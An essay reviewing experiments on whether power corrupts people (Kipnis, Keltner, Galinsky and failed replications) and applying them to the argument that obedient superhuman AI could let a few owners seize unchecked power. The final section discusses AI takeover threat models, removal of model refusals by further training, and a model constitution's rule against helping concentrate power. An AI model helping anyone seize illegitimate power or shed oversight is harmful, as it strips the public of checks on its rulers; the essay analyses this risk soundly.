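# The psychology of power and the risk of AI aligned to a few humans

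## What it means to say that power corrupts

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on whether holding power makes people behave worse. The answer also matters to writers on artificial intelligence, because a good deal of AI safety research tries to make an AI do what its owner wants. Success would still leave open how having that much power would affect the owner.

Here, a person has *power* over others if they control things the others want or fear, and the others have less control over them in return. A landlord has power over a tenant with nowhere else to go, and much less over a tenant with other offers. *From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) defines power similarly, as the ability to control one's own and other people's resources without social interference. A *sense of power* is the feeling of being powerful, which people can have without any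 actual power. Galinsky and colleagues tried to induce it by asking people to recall a time when they had power over somebody, which gave them no control over anyone.

*Superhuman AI* outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. *Obedient AI* follows the intentions or instructions of particular people, whoever they are. *Value-aligned AI* follows moral values, or the good of everyone, so it does not simply take one person's orders. If an owner asked for a plan to ruin a rival, an obedient AI would provide one, whereas a value-aligned AI might refuse. With a kind and sensible owner, the two could behave alike for years, so much of the worry about obedient AI is about what its owner is like or will become.

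### Acton's letter

Discussions of how power corrupts usually start with a sentence by the English historian Lord Acton: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He wrote it on 5 April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, a clergyman whose history of the papacy he had just reviewed. *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* records their argument about how historians should judge popes and kings. Creighton had described the later medieval papacy as tolerant and enlightened. This baffled Acton, because popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had built the Inquisition, with its own tribunal, officials and laws.

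He objected even more to the principle he saw behind it, that a historian should presume in favour of people in high office. Acton wanted historians to presume against such people, and more strongly the more power they held, because the law could not reach them and the historian's verdict had to make up for that. The famous sentence is therefore part of an argument about the burden of proof. Acton supports it with a list of rulers and churchmen he thought wicked, but he does not make the comparison a psychologist would want, with similar men who never held office.

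His next sentence makes a different claim: great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence and no authority. If that is right, some of the badness was there before the office. Creighton's reply contains yet another idea. He thought that the forces behind powerful men largely determine what they do, and that popes were more hemmed in than anyone. When Sixtus IV approved the Spanish Inquisition, Creighton had taken it for official routine, since a refusal would have meant announcing a new principle. (He gave way on that case, and told Acton that Sixtus probably "knew better".)

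### Four explanations

Powerful people's bad behavior has several possible explanations. Power may change them, which psychologists call a *metamorphic effect*, after David Kipnis. People already inclined to behave badly may be more likely to seek or win power, which is a *selection effect*. Power may also weaken the restraints on what people already wanted to do (*disinhibition*). Finally, the pressures of the position itself, such as rivals, fear and flattery, may lead almost anybody to act the same way.

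Suppose a firm promotes an engineer to run a team of eight. Six months later, she snaps at people in meetings and marks down their performance reviews.

We can check for selection by looking at how she treated interns before the promotion. A better test would be for the firm to draw lots among its candidates. If the winners turn out no harsher than the losers, the firm had been promoting harsh people. To test whether her situation made her harsh, the firm could leave her powers unchanged and reduce the pressure by giving her a realistic deadline, moving the colleague who wants her job, and getting her team to bring her bad news as well as good. If she softens, the pressure was causing most of her harshness.

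Telling disinhibition from a change in the person is harder, because in both cases the lottery's winners become harsher than its losers. (Disinhibition is strictly a metamorphic effect too, since power changes the person's conduct, but it doesn't change what the person wants.) To tell the two apart, somebody would have to ask the engineer in confidence, before and after her promotion, what she thinks of her colleagues. If she always thought them lazy and now feels free to say so, power has disinhibited her. If she used to respect them and now thinks them lazy, though their work is as good as ever, she has changed. Disinhibition should also make a gentle person in the same job more openly gentle, so power should make some people harsher and others gentler.

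Corrupt people may be more likely to seek power, and many field studies cannot rule this out, as the review *Interpersonal Power* (2013) points out. One remedy is to compare the same people at different times. Foulk's *Being the boss* describes an experiment on 108 managers over ten workdays. On half of the days the managers did a task meant to make them feel powerful, and on the other days they did a neutral one. Foulk reports results largely in line with Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt. Differences between the same manager's days cannot be explained by the kind of person who becomes a manager. But the experiment varied only the managers' sense of power, not their actual authority.

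### Kipnis's simulated company

Kipnis instead assigned the power himself. In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), he had 28 students play supervisors managing workers at a distance in a simulated company. He gave half of them institutional powers, such as raising or docking a worker's pay or transferring the worker. The other half could only talk to the workers. He told both groups to motivate the workers by whatever means they had.

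The fullest account of the experiment outside Kipnis's own paper is MacLellan's undergraduate thesis, *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013). MacLellan calls the participants MBA students, but Kipnis calls them undergraduates in his abstract, and he is the better authority on his own sample. The difference matters a little because MacLellan cites a 1973 finding that MBA students scored higher than working managers on a test of Machiavellianism, roughly a readiness to manipulate people.

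MacLellan's script, which he adapted from Kipnis's, gives an idea of what supervisors hear in such a study. He told them that two students in the next room were solving Sudoku puzzles, that the supervisors' job was to keep the company profitable by keeping those workers efficient, and that the task was a good test of executive ability. The next room was empty, and an "assistant" emailed output figures that MacLellan had fixed in advance. Because there were no workers and the figures were fixed, a gap between the two groups' ratings has to come from the supervisors.

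Kipnis's supervisors with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32 of them (16 percent). The supervisors without powers relied on persuasion every time. Kipnis then asked all the supervisors to rate the workers' ability and worth to the company, and to say whether they would rehire or promote them. The supervisors with powers gave significantly lower ratings, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the less they thought that worker was worth. Supervisors without powers were almost three times as likely to credit a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation, while those with powers tended to credit something external, such as pay. Thirty-five percent of the supervisors with powers said they would like to meet the worker over a coffee or a coke, compared with 79 percent of those without.

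Kipnis found no difference in self-esteem between the groups. This result doesn't support his later claim that raised self-esteem is one of the metamorphic effects of power. However, MacLellan cites a 2007 study in which power and self-esteem rose together.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The design guaranteed the 100 percent, since people with no other means of influence could only use persuasion. The 198 attempts came from about fourteen people, so they are far from 198 independent observations. The 35 and 79 percent figures represent roughly five people out of fourteen in one group and eleven out of fourteen in the other. By an exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eighteen.

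### From using a lever to looking down on the worker

*Leadership style and leader perceptions of subordinate attributes* (Festa, 1991) sets out Kipnis's theory of how the steps connect. In this theory, a supervisor who has the means to control a worker uses them, and the worker complies. The supervisor concludes that this pressure caused the compliance, and so sees the worker's effort as the supervisor's own achievement. The supervisor has little respect for a worker who seems to act only under pressure, and so rates that worker lower and keeps away. Kipnis guessed, drawing on the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, that this last step happens because people dislike reminders that free will has limits, and so avoid, and at some level despise, anyone who seems not to be in control of their own behaviour.

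On this account, power can corrupt people who are not greedy or cruel, and who would sincerely deny that it had corrupted them. In a 1987 article, Kipnis added that people used to control may refuse to share it even if they hate the idea of dominating others, because they honestly believe the others could not take part in decisions.

The first link in the chain, from having powers to using them, is the best documented in the 1972 experiment, and it has the least to do with corruption. A supervisor who offers a raise for good work is using raises as the company intended. Another problem is *demand effects*, where participants work out what the experimenter expects and supply it. *Interpersonal Power* argues that much of the experimental work on power suffers from this. If an experimenter reads a student a list of powers and then asks for results, the student may well take the list as a hint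 to use them.

People who have power over others don't always use it to influence them. *Conditions Affecting Attempts to Convert Fate Control to Behavior Control* (Callahan, 1973) starts from two earlier experiments in which they mostly did not. In one, supervisors who controlled a worker's rewards cared more about a fair split than about getting better work. Callahan suspected that people need to see such pressure as legitimate. She recruited 80 students who came purely for the money and let each decide how much of a $1.50 reward a worker should get. The men used pay to push for better work when they had wide control over it and their own earnings depended on the worker. The women's results leaned towards paying a worker for what she had done, as Callahan had predicted, but were marginal. Callahan calls the differences small and suspects that other norms held people back from what might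 look like exploitation. So people seem to need both a stake in the outcome and a respectable excuse before they use their power this way.

The second link, in which supervisors take credit for the worker's effort, may be partly good reasoning. A supervisor who has just offered a worker more money could easily be right to say that the worker worked for money. Supervisors with no money to offer had less reason to say so.

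The low ratings are harder to explain away. Working for pay does not make somebody less able, yet the supervisors with powers rated their workers' abilities lower. Selection cannot explain this, because Kipnis assigned the powers arbitrarily. Disinhibition does not fit well either, since the supervisors had no history with these workers and so no old grudge to act on. They could have arrived with a general contempt for workers, but so could the supervisors without powers. The coffee question is weaker evidence, because many decent managers would hesitate to socialise with somebody whose pay they can dock.

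Festa looked for the lower ratings in a much larger sample and did not find them. He told each of 131 leaders to behave either autocratically or democratically while two subordinates worked on a problem, then gave every group a made-up score. The autocratic leaders rated their subordinates, and themselves, about the same as the democratic leaders did. The score had a much larger effect, and leaders who believed their group had done well rated everyone in it more highly. This is substantial evidence against the theory, but the study did not directly repeat Kipnis's. Festa varied the leaders' style but not their control over anything the subordinates wanted. Leaders who are bossy because they were told to be may also not feel that the behavior is their own. Festa mentions a 1981 leadership experiment by Kipnis and colleagues that found some support for the theory.

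### The 1976 studies and the 2013 repeat

In 1976 Kipnis and three colleagues tested the theory outside the laboratory, on dating and married couples and on housewives who employed maids. In Festa's summary, partners who used strong tactics on each other had more control over decisions, showed less affection and thought less of the other person, as Kipnis predicted. But people may also bully partners they already look down on, and Festa points out that correlations like these cannot show which came first. Kipnis's 1972 finding that supervisors gave lower ratings to workers they tried to influence more often has the same problem, since a supervisor may keep pressing a worker who already seems poor.

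MacLellan searched for a direct replication of the 1972 experiment, a repeat by the same method with new participants. He also wrote to specialists, including Deborah Gruenfeld and Jeffrey Pfeffer, and none of them knew of a published one. So he ran a pilot with seven students, four of whom could give workers a two-dollar raise, threaten to deduct two dollars, or dismiss them. Across 28 attempts he counted only two uses of power, one in each group, and the groups did not differ noticeably in how they rated the workers. He suggests that management norms had softened in forty years.

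Seven people are too few to show that. Three of them openly doubted that the workers existed, and none stood to gain or lose money from the workers' output. MacLellan also gives inconsistent counts of the attempts made by supervisors with powers, sixteen in the abstract and twelve in the results.

The larger problem is that his tally covers only threats of punishment, whereas Kipnis's figure also included raises. All four of MacLellan's supervisors with powers offered their workers the two-dollar raise.

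## Keltner and Galinsky on feeling powerful, and what has replicated

Kipnis gave the supervisors in his experiment control over a worker's pay. Many later psychologists have studied the sense of power instead, often using a theory that Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003.

The theory assumes that people have one system that moves them towards things they want (*approach*) and another that makes them stop and look for danger (*inhibition*). Powerful people have more money, praise and comfort than others, and fewer people can get in their way. According to the theory, this activates the approach system, so they are in a better mood, notice rewards more than risks, judge quickly and act on impulse. Powerless people face more threats and punishments, and somebody else controls much of what they want. This activates the inhibition system, so they feel worse,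 study other people closely and think before they act.

The theory mostly predicts that power makes people less inhibited, which can bring out kindness as well as selfishness. Galinsky and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which people who already cared about others' needs became more generous when they had power.

Galinsky and colleagues point out that most of the evidence in 2003 was correlational. For example, US Supreme Court justices in unanimous groups reasoned in less complex terms than justices in majorities that faced dissent. The unanimous justices may have felt secure enough not to weigh both sides, but unanimous cases may also be simpler.

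### The power paradox and the biscuits

Keltner later popularised what he calls the *power paradox*. In *The science behind why power corrupts*, Keltner (2016) says that people gain power by sharing, speaking humbly and looking after others. Feeling powerful then convinces them that they can do almost anything, and they drop those habits.

If Keltner is right, groups promote considerate people, the opposite of what Acton suspected, and power then makes them less considerate. But this can only hold where other people choose who gets power, since someone who inherits a company or seizes a government never had to be considerate.

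Much of Keltner's evidence compares people who already differ in power or wealth. He says that about three quarters of rude acts at work come from people in power, and that richer people shoplift more. Selection could explain both. His main example of randomly assigned power is what he calls the "Cookie Monster Study", in which three students write policy proposals together with one of them in charge. Halfway through, an experimenter brings in five biscuits. Everyone takes one and nobody wants to take the last, so the experimenters look at who takes the fourth. Keltner says the leader took it about two thirds of the time, and that leaders were also more likely to eat with their mouths open and drop crumbs.

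If leadership made no difference, the leader would take the fourth biscuit about a third of the time. Whether two thirds is impressive depends on the number of groups, which no published paper gives. A forum answer, *Is the story of the fourth cookie true*, traces the study to an unpublished 1998 manuscript by Ward and Keltner, cited in the 2003 theory paper. An experiment like this probably did happen, but nobody can check it, so it should not count for much as evidence.

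Keltner also mentions Paul Piff's finding that drivers of more expensive cars were more likely to cut across a pedestrian's path. Piff and colleagues published it in 2012, in a paper of seven studies linking higher social class to unethical conduct. An expensive car is a sign of wealth rather than of control over other people, and the researchers did not assign the cars at random. Gregory Francis, another psychologist, objected that year that studies of that size were unlikely to succeed seven times out of seven, which suggests that unsuccessful results went unreported. Piff's rigged Monopoly game does assign the advantage, giving one player $200 for passing "Go" and the other $100. The journalist interviewing Keltner had played it on the winning side and admitted that it affected his mood, but his account is only an anecdote.

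### Blackjack, a fan and a shared pool

Galinsky and colleagues directly tested whether power leads to action. In their first experiment, 32 students and university staff were told they would build a Lego model. The experimenters randomly chose some of them as managers, who would direct and grade the builders and divide a $15 bonus. Before the building started, everyone played a hand of simulated blackjack, holding 16 against a dealer's ten. Taking a card is the better bet, although most professionals decline. Twelve of the 13 managers (92 percent) took a card, compared with 11 of the 19 builders (58 percent). Among 17 people tested later without any role, 59 percent took one.

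The managers had also just been falsely told that their answers to a leadership questionnaire made them the best suited to the job, which might make anyone a little bolder.

The second experiment used *power priming* to induce a sense of power. Undergraduates wrote about a time when they had power over somebody (the high-power group) or when somebody had power over them (the low-power group). To reinforce the feeling, the high-power group then divided lottery tickets between themselves and another person, while the low-power group guessed how another person would divide them. Everyone did this at a desk with a fan blowing straight at the chair. Of the 59 people in the analysis, 69 percent of the high-power group moved the fan or turned it off, compared with 42 percent of the low-power group.

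Both results are fragile. If one more manager had declined the card, or one more person in the high-power group had put up with the fan, the difference in that study would have lost statistical significance on the usual test.

The third experiment is the most relevant to corruption. 155 business students wrote about having power, lacking power or the previous day, then played one of two games with a shared pool of points. In one game they could take up to ten points a round for themselves, and in the other they could give up to ten away. Across both games, the high-power group took or gave 6.31 points on average, compared with 5.39 for the neutral group and 5.06 for the low-power group. Galinsky and colleagues conclude that power leads people to act, whether the action helps or harms others.

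In one game, the high-power group gave 5.38 points, compared with 4.14 for the neutral group and 3.84 for the low-power group, a significant difference. In the other, the high-power group took 7.20 points, compared with 6.70 and 6.33, but that difference was not significant. So this experiment shows more clearly that thinking about power made people more generous than that it made them take more.

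### The forehead and the restaurant

In 2006 Galinsky, Joe Magee, Ena Inesi and Gruenfeld reported that power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. In their best-known experiment, 57 students were primed with high or low power and then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. In the high-power group, 33 percent drew the letter as if they were reading it themselves, so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent in the low-power group.

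Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and ran an adapted version online with American and British participants. Only the online American results were in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

An odds ratio compares the odds of something happening in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. In the original study, the odds of a backwards E were about 1 to 2 in the high-power group and about 1 to 7 in the low-power group, a ratio of about 3.6. The interval in the repeat is roughly the range of true values that fit the new data, and it includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. The abstract does not say which group's odds are the numerator, but flipping the ratio would only change the interval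 to between 0.75 and 1.82, which also includes 1. Either way, the data fit a modest effect in either direction but not one as large as the original.

Another of the 2006 experiments has since had a much larger test. In the original, 42 students imagined a bad dinner at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then emailed the friend that the place was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend did not, so students who expected the friend to notice it were assuming that the friend shared their knowledge. They rated how sincere the friend would find the message, with lower scores meaning less sincere. The high-power group averaged 3.74 and the low-power group 4.84, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations (d = 0.77), which psychologists would call fairly large.

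*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with 2,969 people at twenty North American universities and online. The two groups averaged 3.75 and 3.80, a difference of d = 0.03 (interval −0.04 to 0.10). Only one of the 21 samples showed a significant difference in the predicted direction, which could easily be chance.

The task was one of many in a half-hour session, which might have weakened a delicate effect. But the same participants showed a strong Stroop effect, meaning they were slower to name the colour of a word when it spelled a different colour, so they were paying attention. Ebersole and colleagues had also taken advice on the design from Galinsky and Inesi.

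Both groups in the replication scored almost exactly like the original high-power group. Only the original low-power students differed, in that they thought the friend would take the email as more sincere. The 2006 experiment had only 42 students, so this difference may have been chance. If it was real, it may mean that feeling powerless makes people more careful to consider what others know.

### Does the priming work?

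A priming experiment may fail because power has no effect on the outcome or because the task didn't make people feel powerful. Three preregistered studies by Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell, reported in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, help distinguish these explanations. The researchers expected people who felt powerful to care less about their reputations, which would help explain why the powerful behave badly in public. The first study used recalled memories and the second used words related to power, but neither significantly changed how powerful people felt. In the third, a modified memory task did make people feel more powerful, but the researchers still found no evidence that it affected concern for reputation.

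Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, also found little support for the claim that power priming improves golf putting. The original effect was d = 0.71. Across the replications, which had 603 participants and also used other tasks, it was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22. The priming task was the same one used in the fan experiment, though golf has little to do with corruption. In the first replication, outside raters saw far more power in the high-power group's stories than in the neutral group's, but the two groups gave similar ratings of how much in charge they had felt in the situation they described (3.53 and 3.27 out of 5). In the second, the high-power group did report feeling more in charge but still did not putt significantly better.

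That question is a poor check in any case, because it is about the remembered event. Someone can truthfully report having been in charge of a summer camp ten years ago and feel no more powerful now. When researchers check their priming this way, they mostly learn that participants followed the instructions.

Fraud is a further worry in this literature. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, admitted in 2011 that he had invented data, and journals later retracted dozens of his papers. He had co-written work on power with Joris Lammers, including a 2009 experiment on 113 people, also co-written with Janka Stoker. The experiment distinguished *social power*, which is influence over others, from *personal power*, which is freedom from others' influence. Both kinds reportedly increased approach, but they had opposite effects on stereotyping. Stapel's name on a paper does not prove that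 its data were false, but it makes independent replication more valuable.

In *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, Mayiwar and Lai (2019) repeated the study with 295 people. They did not find the original effects on approach. Social power produced less stereotyping than personal power, but neither group differed significantly from the neutral group, and the effects were considerably smaller than in the original.

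*Social and Personal Power*, a published reply, argues that these results "largely support ours". It attributes the weak stereotyping results to an unreliable measure and the missing effects on approach to changed instructions. It also counts the similar levels of approach produced by the two kinds of power as a success. This last point is unconvincing because two tasks that had no effect would also produce similar levels. The stereotyping result deserves more credit because the two groups did differ.

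### The defence from easy memories

Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, including Galinsky, offer a more general defence in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017). They argue that recalling a memory of power makes people feel powerful only if the memory comes to mind easily. People who have to search hard for an example may conclude that they are not very powerful. If so, a replication could fail because its participants struggled to recall an example.

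In three online experiments, with 97, 146 and 100 people, participants recalled having or lacking power and then rated how easy the recall had been. The experiments measured how confident participants felt, how long they would put off a landlord's request to move out, and how acceptable they found speeding to an appointment. The speeding question came from a 2010 paper that Stapel co-wrote. Among people who found recall easy, those who recalled having power felt more confident, delayed longer and were more accepting of speeding. Among people who found it harder, these effects disappeared or tended in the opposite direction. Across all participants, power had no significant effect on the landlord or speeding questions.

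People rated the ease of recall only after answering the main questions, so their answers may have affected the ratings. The fourth experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning 202 people to recall either two experiences or eight. Among those who recalled two, the high-power group was clearly more confident than the low-power group, scoring 5.26 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale. Among those who recalled eight, the scores were 4.76 and 4.62. Lammers and colleagues add that people who had to write about power eight times should have been the most likely to guess what the experimenters wanted, yet they showed the smaller effect. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about demand effects. But the experiment measured only confidence, so it does not show that recalling power easily makes anyone behave worse.

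The defence also does not easily explain the *Many Labs 3* result. In the first three of Lammers's experiments, participants found recall easy, rating it above 5 out of 7 on average. If students elsewhere are similar, most of the 2,969 participants in *Many Labs 3* should have found it easy too, and at least a small effect should have shown up.

Researchers could test the defence by repeating the restaurant experiment with a few thousand people, randomly assigned to an easy or a hard version of the memory task. Participants should rate the difficulty before they read about the email, and a control group should write about an ordinary day. The researchers would register in advance that they expect an effect only in the easy version. If the easy version produces no effect, the difficulty of the task cannot explain why the earlier replication failed.

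### High power or low power?

The group that writes about an ordinary day lets researchers separate the effects of feeling powerful from those of feeling powerless. Suppose that remembering a bad boss makes people timid and remembering being the boss does nothing. A study that compares only those two groups will find that the "powerful" are bolder, and researchers may wrongly conclude that power emboldens people.

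In *Low power individuals in social power research*, Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) checked how common this problem was in 399 studies. Of these, 64.4 percent compared high power only with low power, and 17 percent included both along with a neutral group. Researchers who had no neutral group credited their result to high power 52.5 percent of the time and to low power 6.2 percent, although their design could not support either conclusion.

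The blackjack and shared-pool experiments had neutral groups, and in both, the high-power group differed from the others. The fan, forehead and restaurant experiments had no neutral group. In two new experiments, Schaerer and colleagues found that people low in power took less action than people high in power, but treated others as tools for their own ends just as much. The researchers suggest that unequal relationships may encourage both sides to use each other.

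This matters for whether power corrupts. People who gain great power usually start with an ordinary sense of power rather than feeling powerless, so an effect of powerlessness would be of little use in predicting how they will change.

| Finding | Original evidence | Replication | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders take the extra biscuit | Unpublished 1998 manuscript | Original details lost | Anecdote |
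| Power leads to action | Three experiments with 32, 59 and 155 people | Schaerer and colleagues found less action under low power than high power | Plausible, size uncertain |
| Power leads people to draw the E backwards | 57 people; 33 against 12 percent | Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk: odds ratio 0.85 (0.55 to 1.33) | Original size very unlikely |
| Power makes people misjudge what others know | 42 people; d = 0.77 | Ebersole and colleagues: 2,969 people; d = 0.03 | Failed |
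| Social and personal power affect stereotyping differently | 113 people; Stapel a co-author | Mayiwar and Lai: 295 people; smaller difference | Partly supported, disputed |

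## The argument against AI that obeys one person or a few

Some writers on AI fear that obedient superhuman AI could end in disaster even if it worked perfectly. Put together from several of them, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers may succeed in building superhuman AI that obeys particular people.
2. Its owners will no longer need anyone else's labour, loyalty or consent, so the usual checks on powerful people will disappear.
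3. The owners will be worse than the average person, or will become worse.
4. Nobody will then be able to correct them.
5. So the outcome may be terrible even though the AI works as intended.

The psychology of power bears mainly on premise 3. The other premises matter too, because an owner's bad character does less damage while other people can refuse to cooperate.

### Would the AI obey only a few people?

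On a common definition, an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Friederich, a critic of alignment research, concludes that fully aligned AI would by definition help its operators with anything at all. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that this depends on whose goals the AI serves. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, writes the choice as a formula, in which the AI scores each possible outcome:

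score = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + c₃u₃ + …

Here u₁ is how much the first person values the outcome, c₁ is the weight the AI gives that person, and the weights add up to 1. A company could set the weights by shareholding, or give one person a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. The AI could then ruin everyone left out of the sum without lowering the score, unless the people included in it minded. If the sum includes everyone whose interests matter, Friederich's argument fails.

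The best reason to doubt premise 1 is that AI companies already train their models to refuse some orders. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes the constitution's rule that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The rule applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

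As written, this rules out the kind of obedience that premise 1 describes, but it has several weak points. Anthropic admits that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document. The rule covers only illegitimate concentrations of power, so somebody has to judge which ones are illegitimate. The constitution also gives top priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, including Anthropic's decisions to shut Claude down or train a new model. A Claude that refused to help with a coup might therefore still let the company replace it with a model that would help, although Anthropic could hardly call that decision legitimate. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the document doesn't specify who has to approve changes to it. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects more generally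 that the real power lies with the company that builds and sells the model.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a tiny amount of further training can remove a model's refusals, and that customers pay for assistants that do as they ask. They think a superhuman AI that truly had the goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed. The hard part is training it to have that goal reliably, and finding a developer willing to give up control. Premise 1 is only that AI may obey a few people, which is plausible.

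### Would the owners stop needing other people?

Most rulers depend on soldiers to follow orders and on workers to do their jobs. Hibbard fears that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. If AI also did the farming and engineering, a general strike would not hurt the rulers either. Creighton told Acton that popes were more constrained than anyone, but the owner of such AI would face few constraints.

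Many people who worry about AI believe that a superhuman AI with its own goals could overpower humanity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that, to be consistent, these people should accept that someone could use an obedient one to do the same.

The main objection is that this owner would have rivals. If five governments had equally good AI, each would have to bargain with the other four. Premise 2 therefore holds only if one AI, or one alliance, is well ahead. Rivals are also better at restraining each other than at protecting everybody else, and the five might agree to divide the world among themselves. Hibbard considers the choice between one system and many a dilemma, because nobody can predict how competing systems would interact, while a single system's absolute power would tempt people to abuse it.

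Premise 2 is also less convincing about the years before machines can do nearly everything than about the time after. During those years, the owner still needs technicians, guards and suppliers, and any of them might tell someone or refuse to help.

### Why expect the owners to be bad?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say it is plausible that no human can be trusted with so much power, but they cite no psychological research for this. Other writers give reasons, but these differ a lot from one another.

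One reason is evolutionary. Ancestors who gained power and used it to favour themselves and their children would have left more descendants. But few people would follow a man who announced this plan, and people are imperfect liars. Evolution may therefore have favoured people who sincerely want to overthrow a corrupt chief for the good of the tribe, but who love power once they have it and come to believe they deserve a bigger share. Such a rebel has no secret plan, so he cannot predict his own corruption by examining his motives. On this view, someone who notices the temptation and resists it should still look for ways to avoid seizing power, rather than conclude that he is fit to rule.

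This argument is made without citing any experiments. Its account of history is also doubtful, since hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly equal and to stop any one man from rising far above the others. Even if the tendency exists, people may differ in how strongly they have it, and different ways of choosing leaders may promote different kinds of people.

Hibbard concludes from experiments that powerful people have trouble perceiving others' feelings and circumstances. Fiske and Dépret (1996) found that people with power look for less information about others and stereotype them more. Kraus, Côté and Keltner (2010) found that people from lower social classes judge emotions more accurately. Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi (2014) used magnetic brain stimulation on people watching someone else act, and found a weaker mirroring response in those with more power. Hibbard grants that some of the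 richest people devote their lives to helping the poorest.

The evidence is weaker than Hibbard's summary of it. Kraus and colleagues studied social class, which raises the same problems as Piff's study of expensive cars. Hibbard describes Hogeveen's participants as people of higher social position, but Hogeveen and colleagues used power priming, which has a poor replication record. All three studies also concern noticing other people. An owner with a superhuman AI could ask it how everyone feels, so the risk depends on whether he would care about the answer.

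Another argument is that human values, like machine-learning systems, may fail in unfamiliar conditions. An image-recognition program can do well on pictures like those it was trained on and fail badly on unfamiliar ones, or on pictures altered to fool it. People learn right and wrong in ordinary lives, and enormous power could put them in situations where their moral reactions are close to random. An obedient AI might make this worse. If its owner asked for whatever he would like best, or for the most convincing case for a plan, it could find temptations he cannot resist and arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

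One reply is that people, unlike image classifiers, can notice when a situation is strange and stop to think. Careful reasoning has worked in many settings very unlike those in which humans evolved. But it also produces grand theories, and a gut feeling that killing is wrong may be the only thing that stops someone from acting on one. Gut feelings are less useful when the question is, say, whether to switch off a computer game in which conscious creatures have evolved. Reason and instinct can check each other, but cults and Nazism suggest that they can also fail together. Another reply is that, even if all this is true, getting AI to do what people intend is the more urgent problem.

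The comparison is not based on psychological studies. It gives reason to expect erratic choices from owners, even kind ones, whereas Acton warned of wicked choices.

Tom Davidson's argument in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) is mostly about who would seize power. He argues that the people who would seize control of the world are more likely than most to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). He cites no psychological studies for this, but the claim is somewhat plausible without them, because most people don't want to rule the world and those who do are unlikely to be a random sample of the population.

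### Do unpleasant people get more power?

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues tested a related kind of selection in *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work* (2020). They measured the personalities of American undergraduates and business students, then asked about their power at work about fourteen years later. The measure of power combined influence over decisions, control over subordinates and rank. One study included 457 people and the other 214, whose colleagues also rated them.

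Disagreeable students ended up with about as much power as others. Students who were one standard deviation more disagreeable had, on average, 0.045 standard deviations more power in the first study (interval −0.04 to 0.14) and 0.02 more in the second (−0.12 to 0.15). The figure for extraversion was about 0.25 in both studies, so the method could detect an effect of personality.

The second study suggests why. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which went with having more power, but they were also less generous, which went with having less. These tendencies roughly cancelled out.

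Generosity benefits a person whose colleagues can withhold their help. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that strong alliances are generally important to power in all areas of life. An owner whose AI did all the work would not need alliances, so selfishness would harm him less. Anderson and colleagues ask whether being disagreeable might help in an organisation where social relationships matter little. However, the first owners of superhuman AI will probably have risen through ordinary companies and governments, where relationships do matter.

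The study is evidence against the idea that people at the top of organisations were nastier to begin with. It is less relevant to Davidson's claim, which is about which of those people would go on to take over the world. The participants were also mostly in their thirties and worked in all sorts of jobs, and very few can have been running anything large.

Anderson and colleagues measured disagreeableness again at the end of the study, and it was still not associated with having more power. If power had made people more disagreeable, the powerful should by then have been more disagreeable than the rest. Anderson and colleagues nevertheless suggest that powerful people's bad behaviour may be a product of their position. The study's results do not support this, though it could still be true of behaviour that a personality questionnaire misses, or of people with much greater power.

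Elections may select differently, because voters may like selfishness in someone who bargains on their behalf. In the laboratory games of *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, small groups elected people to play for them. After the first game, the representatives who won re-election had contributed less than those voters rejected. But selfish and fair players each mostly voted for candidates like themselves, and the comparison of re-elected and rejected representatives rests on only 15 pairs.

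### Does real power change people?

The best test of how power affects people would assign it at random. Very close elections come close to this, because the winners and losers should be much alike beforehand. *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (Enemark et al., 2016) compared Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost an election, using games that measure reciprocity, the tendency to return favours. Holding office increased reciprocity.

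This is better evidence of change than any priming experiment, because the politicians had real power and selection can't easily explain the difference. It is harder to say whether they had changed for the worse, because reciprocity keeps ordinary political bargains going but also makes bribery work. In *Measuring Corruption in the Field Using Behavioral Games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues had local leaders and citizens in Mozambique play a game that allowed bribes. Citizens sent bribes to leaders whom the researchers had seen taking community money, and those leaders were likely to return the favour.

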